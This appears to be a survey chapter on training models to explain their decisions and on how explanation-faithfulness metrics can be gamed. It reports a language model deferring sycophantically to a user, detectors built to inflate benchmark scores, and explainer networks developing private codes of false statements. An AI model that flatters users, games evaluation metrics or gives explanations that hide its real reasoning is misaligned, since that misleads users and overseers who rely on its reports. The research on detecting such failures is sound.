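Hase and Potts train models directly on a version of the test by prediction. They reward reasoning that lets an observer predict the model's answer to a changed question, and a language model rewrites reasoning that fails. In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last donut, and the prompt suggests that it wasn't. In its reasoning, the trained model first writes that most people would call it unacceptable, then adds, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective".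 The model still defers to the user, but readers can now see this in its reasoning.

On the questions about sentence pairs, the observer detected 87% of influential hints, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. The training also worked for kinds of hint that were new to the model, provided they favoured an answer. It barely helped with hints against an answer, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. For ordinary related questions without hints, the observer's accuracy rose by only about 2 percentage points. The training usually lowered the model's accuracy on the task by 1 or 2 points.

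Karvonen and colleagues achieved broader transfer by training on behaviour from real conversations. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the error only once in 30. Models that learned to predict the effects of such edits also improved on new kinds of prompt and on planted hints. Training them to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

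### A target that moves

Koh and colleagues could label an x-ray for bone spurs once and use the label to train any number of networks, because whether the knee has bone spurs does not depend on the network. But an explanation such as "I refused the loan because of her debts" may be true of one network and false of another. It can also become false of the same network during training, if learning to explain its decisions changes how the network makes them.

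Cheah and colleagues say this is why nobody can prepare faithful labels once and reuse them. Yet they computed the influence of each insertion only once, using the model before training. They acknowledge that these labels may have gone out of date and that some of the improvement may come from the model's decisions moving towards the old labels. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the final evaluation used the trained model's decisions or the original's. If it used the original's, a high score shows how well the new explanations fit the model before training, not after.

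Training a model to explain its answers can change how it produces them, which can make the training labels wrong. Hase and Potts address this by collecting new answers and scoring the reasoning again before each round of training. Li and colleagues freeze the model they want to explain and train a copy to describe it. This keeps the labels accurate, but they concede that it is not self-explanation in the strictest sense, because training makes the copy different from the original.

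Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, show that old labels can be good enough if the model's behaviour stays close to what it was. Their loss is

L = L_explanation + λ L_drift

where L_explanation measures errors against the old labels and L_drift penalises changes in the model's ordinary answers. The answers still changed somewhat. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour in 79% of cases for planted hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals, although no label had described that behaviour. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old model better than the current one.

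A further experiment suggests why. Guo and colleagues copied internal activity from one run of the model into another at many points. The effects of this copying on the answer and on the explanation had a correlation of 0.89 with the penalty and 0.53 without it. The model therefore seems to produce its explanations partly from the same internal activity that produces its answers, a connection that self-explanations normally lack. These results concern simple questions, such as whether removing a hint would change the answer, so they do not show that old labels would work for a full account of a loan decision.

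Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, ask a model to state a rule for its behaviour, such as how it handles requests that encourage discrimination, and separately collect its responses to such requests. Training uses no fixed labels and rewards agreement between the rule and the responses, and the developer chooses which of the two training may change. When they adjusted the rules, another model's predictions of when the first would refuse improved from 36% to 92%. When they adjusted the behaviour, the failure rate on a set of harmful requests fell from 15.0% to 0.5%.

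As with Plumb and colleagues' fidelity measure, the score can improve because the model's behavior has changed to match the explanation. For harmful requests, the developer may want that change. A bank that rewarded agreement between its model's explanations and decisions, without holding the decisions constant, could end up with accurate explanations because the model had started to reject different applicants.

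## Testing a model that was trained to pass the test

A bank that puts a faithfulness score into its network's training loss will usually see the score improve. It still has to check whether the explanations have become more faithful, because training can raise the score without improving them.

An auditor who runs a removal test on a finished model can change only the explanation, so a good score suggests that the model depends on the words the explanation selects. A developer who trains on the same score also changes the model, whose outputs determine the score. Of the two ERASER scores, comprehensiveness compares the model's output for the full text with its output when the selected words are removed, and sufficiency compares it with the output for the selected words alone. The task data contains only full texts, so the task loss constrains only the full-text output, and training can set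 the other two outputs to whatever gives the best score.

Suppose a classifier gives the label "positive" a probability of 0.9 for a long film review. It has also learned to give 0.9 to any short extract from the review and 0 to any remainder. Then

comprehensiveness = 0.9 − 0 = 0.9

sufficiency = 0.9 − 0.9 = 0

The comprehensiveness is the highest possible for this prediction, and a sufficiency of 0 means that the model is as confident given only the extract as it is given the whole review. But the scores are the same whether the explanation selects "wonderful" and "moving" or "the" and "of", so these two perfect scores give no information about the explanation. Combining them does not help. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* uses the harmonic mean of two similar scores, which is low when an explanation does well on only one of them, but here every explanation does well on both.

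### Inflated benchmark scores

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, built models that behave much like this one. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.) They left an ordinary classifier unchanged and put a second network, a detector, in front of it. The detector learned to recognise whether a text was complete, contained only the words an explanation had selected, or contained only the words left over. For the two kinds of fragment, it also learned to infer the label the classifier had predicted for the full text. Complete texts went to the classifier. The system gave that label a probability of 1 for selected words and 0 for leftover words.

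The table shows comprehensiveness before and after the detector was added. Each explanation selected 10% of the words. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage.

| Explanation method | Film reviews | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 → 0.89 | 0.05 → 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | 0.03 → 0.73 |
| LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | 0.09 → 0.73 |
| Random words | 0.01 → 0.65 | 0.01 → 0.65 |

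The figures for random words are identical on both datasets, so one pair may be a copying error. Sufficiency improved less, by an average of 0.05 on film reviews and 0.20 on BoolQ. It had less room to improve, since on film reviews the classifier's confidence already averaged 86% when it saw only the selected words.

The explanations were no more faithful than before, because the explanations and predictions were the same and only the response to fragments had changed. With the detector, random words scored 0.65 on film reviews, compared with 0.38 for LIME without it.

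A comparison with random words would immediately expose the problem in the example of the two perfect scores, but it might not here. Hsia and colleagues trained a separate detector for each explanation method, and a detector trained to recognise what LIME leaves behind may not react to what a random selection leaves behind. LIME would then appear to beat chance by a wide margin.

### The same failure without a deliberate trick

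Hsia and colleagues set out to inflate the scores, but Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that ordinary training can inflate them by itself. The study examines natural-language autoencoders, which use two networks to explain a language model's internal activity. One network describes the activity in words, and the other tries to reconstruct it from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, and users then judge the description by the same reconstruction score.

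One such system, released for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B, scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto changed specific claims in its descriptions to false alternatives, one at a time. The reconstruction became noticeably worse for only about 2% of 1,517 claims, so the score mostly reflected the general topic. The true share is probably higher, because in a control test this kind of check detected a topic known to be present only 28% of the time.

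Dingeto also trained small systems on artificial data, where the correct description was known. In all five runs with standard training, the two networks developed private codes, meaning false statements that the reconstruction relied on. When Dingeto replaced the reconstructing network with one trained separately, the share of coded statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true statements remained useful.

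Training the system with a reward for making claims that affect the reconstruction increased that reward, but an independent check of individual claims showed no improvement. The system had merged and restructured its sentences, which changed what the reward counted.

### Attempts to repair the tests

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proposed EVAL-X, a test to catch explanations that encode the answer in which words they select, for example by selecting a comma for every negative review. A separate evaluator network learns to predict the correct label from randomly masked texts. It then receives only the selected words, and it should be unable to predict the label from a comma.

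Hsia and colleagues also found a way around this test. They took the classifier's prediction and, using nothing else about the classifier, selected the words in the review most typical of that label in the training data. The evaluator recovered the correct label 83.7% of the time from 10 such words and 92.4% of the time from 100, compared with the classifier's own accuracy of 92.5%. These words may be good evidence for the label, which is what EVAL-X checks, but that does not show the classifier used them.

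Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, responded with a stricter test. By their definition, an explanation encodes the answer if the choice of words reveals more about the label than the words themselves do. Their score subtracts a penalty for this extra information:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × (extra information about the label in the choice of words)

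With a large enough α, an explanation that does not encode the answer provably always scores higher than one that does. EVAL-X guarantees only that the best possible explanation does not encode the answer, and Remove and Retrain does not guarantee even that.

The difference matters when explanations have to be short. In one experiment, each image had four patches, and the colour of one patch determined which of two animal photographs decided the label. Puli and colleagues tested an explanation method that was introduced with EVAL-X and meant to avoid encoding. When it could select only one patch, it always selected the deciding photograph and left out the colour that made it decisive. EVAL-X gave this kind of explanation a score of −0.41, better than the −0.61 it gave to always selecting the same patch. STRIPE-X ranked them in the opposite order, scoring the first −0.87 and the second −0.61.

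Puli and colleagues found the same fault in the language model Llama 3. They asked it to judge reviews that ended either with "That is it" or with an instruction to swap the two adjectives. They also told it to list every word it had relied on. For more than 70% of the reviews, it named the right adjective but omitted the final sentence, which determined which adjective counted.

STRIPE-X detects only encoding. An explanation that always selects the same irrelevant word encodes nothing, so with a large α it outranks a more informative explanation that leaves something out. The score also depends on estimated probabilities, and errors in these can penalise a sound explanation or fail to penalise one that encodes. To test a model rather than the data, the auditor has to use the model's predictions as the labels.

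Masked fine-tuning partly protects comprehensiveness and sufficiency from gaming. It rewards the correct label on masked text, so it does not train the model to drop its predicted probability to zero whenever words are missing. If a developer then added comprehensiveness to the loss, training would reward that drop.

### When optimising a measure is legitimate

Zhou and Shah (2022) argue in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* that if a measure represents what people want from an explanation, it seems odd not to optimise it. To test this, they took a trained classifier of film-review sentences and used beam search to look for the ranking of words with the best combination of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The resulting ranking scored 0.74 for comprehensiveness, compared with 0.68 for LIME, and 0.02 for sufficiency (where lower is better), compared with 0.03.

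They then looked for signs that the search had exploited the measure, but optimising the scores had done little harm. One test used a score the search had not targeted: the share of words an auditor must remove to reverse the prediction. This was 25.2% for the search and 28.1% for LIME. They also trained classifiers on texts with planted clues. The search found every planted word when the clue was a single added word. When the clues were small replacements throughout the text, such as "the" for "a", it found 60%, slightly less than SHAP's 65%.

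The classifier stayed fixed in these experiments, so the search could choose different words but not change how the classifier responded to them. The result therefore does not contradict Hsia and colleagues, who changed the classifier's responses without changing the words. They also accept that optimising a measure is not cheating in itself. Efforts to reduce errors on ImageNet, for example, required real advances in image recognition.

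Training a model on a measure is safe when the measure directly tests what users are promised, on the cases they care about. Suppose a bank tells each applicant how many points she would gain by paying off $1,000 of debt. The bank can train the network to make this figure match the change in its score when the same application is entered with $1,000 less debt. If the two match for new applicants, the bank's statement is true, regardless of how training produced the match. The bank must still check that the network remains accurate and has not learned to ignore debt.

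Comprehensiveness comes with no such guarantee. Real film reviews aren't missing their most important words, so the drop in confidence when those words are removed matters only as evidence of how the model processes complete reviews. Training can produce that drop without making the model rely on those words when the review is complete.

### Three strengths of evidence

When a measure is only a sign of the desired property, a good result is stronger evidence if the measure differs more from what training rewarded. A low training loss on new data is the weakest evidence. It rules out memorisation, but a trick that produces good scores without the desired property can work on new data too. Hsia and colleagues, for example, obtained their inflated scores on test texts. Two of Steerling-8B's four interpretability metrics provide this weakest kind of evidence. Success under a different intervention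 that tests the same criterion is stronger evidence, because a trick suited to one intervention may fail on another. Success on a criterion that training did not reward is stronger still.

The table applies this to a bank's network.

| Trained for | Training loss on new data | Same criterion, different intervention | Criterion not trained for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | The explanation predicts how the score responds to small random changes | It also predicts the effect of replacing an entry with another applicant's | It helps an engineer find an error nobody had noticed |
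| Stability | The network's curvature is low for new applicants | A deliberate search for harmful small changes fails to displace the main reasons | The reasons survive when the bank retrains the network |
| Understandability | Explanations of new cases name at most four factors | Readers can predict which way the score moves when an entry changes | Readers notice when the network is wrong |

A model can do well on one criterion and badly on another. Cheah and colleagues trained language models to mention influences on their answers and report correlations of up to 0.69 on held-out datasets, but the skill hardly carried over to a different kind of influence. Chen and colleagues' curvature penalty, used alone, gave no protection against a deliberate attack on tabular data. People who saw the coefficients of a short apartment-price model became better at predicting its output but worse at noticing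 its mistakes.

Some results do hold up in the last column. Fel and colleagues trained smoother networks, and the explanations also became more consistent across retrained networks. Gao and colleagues used a circuit to predict an error on long nested lists, which had played no part in finding the circuit.

A failure in the last column is harder to interpret than a success. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) describes a test by Ding and Koehn that compares a model's attributions with those of a smaller model trained to imitate it. Low similarity may mean that the explanation method is unstable, or that the smaller model learned to give the same answers for different reasons.

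### Checking a designed model

The first step is to state what the explanation claims and which interventions the claim covers. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that faithfulness tests differ in which claim they test, which altered inputs they compare and how they combine the results. They prove that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third common score can each rank two explanations in the opposite order from the others. They argue that the explanation's purpose must determine which test to use.

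Saying that debt was the main reason for refusing a loan is incomplete without a point of comparison. The CFPB comment gives two examples, the average for all applicants and the average for those at or just above the passing score. Suppose that, relative to all applicants, an applicant's debts lower her score by 8 points and her short residence lowers it by 5. Applicants just above the passing score have debts much like hers, so relative to them her debts lower her score by 1 point and her short residence still lowers it by 5. The main reason changes from debt to short residence, even though the network is the same. Shanklin and colleagues analyse a procedure from researchers at Wells Fargo that uses a single approved reference profile instead. The bank should choose its comparison before it trains the network and test the explanations by replacing entries with values from that comparison.

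It should also keep some tests out of both training and model selection. If a developer trains twenty equally good versions and keeps the one with the best score, that score will usually be too high because of random variation. If the standard deviation between versions is 0.03, the excess will average about 0.06, even though no loss term rewarded a high score on the test.

An explanation method can escape detection even without access to the evaluator's exact weights. Hsia and colleagues trained four copies of EVAL-X with different random seeds and used their votes to select words. When 50 or more words were selected, the original evaluator's accuracy stayed within ten percentage points of the classifier's, their threshold for escaping detection. A held-out test should therefore use a different kind of intervention. Planted answers are especially useful because, as Zhou and Shah point out,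 the explanation method has no access to the answer it would need to optimise its score.

Dingeto gives an example of what an independent check can catch. The study's remedy trains a language model together with small predictors so that chosen facts stay readable in the model's internal activity. With 512 chosen words, the first version of this training reached a low loss, but a newly trained probe could not read any of the facts. Most of the words were absent from most passages, so the predictors had reached the low loss by always predicting "absent". Giving more weight to the rare cases where a word was present fixed the problem.

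Next, the developer needs three comparisons. The first is with a randomised version, such as a randomly chosen explanation of the same length or a network with some parts frozen at random values. The second is with an ordinarily trained model of the same size, which shows what the special training added. The third is with a post-hoc method applied to the designed model. If SHAP explains that model better than its built-in explanation does, as happened on one measure in Hammer and colleagues' experiments, the design may have made the model easier to explain without providing the best explanation.

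The developer should also report how much the explanation leaves out. When Dingeto used probes to check descriptions of an ordinary small model, every claim they flagged was false, but they caught only 27 of 733. Reporting only that the flags were reliable would have hidden this. After the special training, the probes could check 100% of the claims about the chosen facts, up from 37%, but they still covered only those facts. A model also may not use the facts that probes can read from it. When Dingeto altered the internal activity that contained the chosen facts, the model's behaviour hardly changed. For a loan score, the bank should therefore report how many points come from named factors, unnamed factors and the remainder, and check that changing the named factors changes the score.

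The last step is to test the explanations on people who did not build the model. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) studied ten systems from a public leaderboard for question answering, along with five artificial ones. Each system gave an answer and selected the sentences that supported it, and the leaderboard ranked systems by how much their answers and sentences overlapped with those marked by humans. Seventy-five participants each judged 25 answers from one system. Most correlations between the automatic scores and the participants' judgements were below 0.5.

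Schuff and colleagues also compared systems submitted at different times. The correlation between the ranking score and people's judgements fell from moderate to weak, and in some cases became negative. They attribute this to Goodhart's law. However, the evidence for a decline is only suggestive. There were just ten real systems, so each period contained very few, and the later ones may have been too similar for their order to mean much.

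Participants' opinions are not enough either. Schuff and colleagues cite an experiment in which people preferred one decision aid but performed better with another. A bank should therefore give applicants its refusal letters and ask them which changes would have got them the loan, then run those changes through the network to check their answers.
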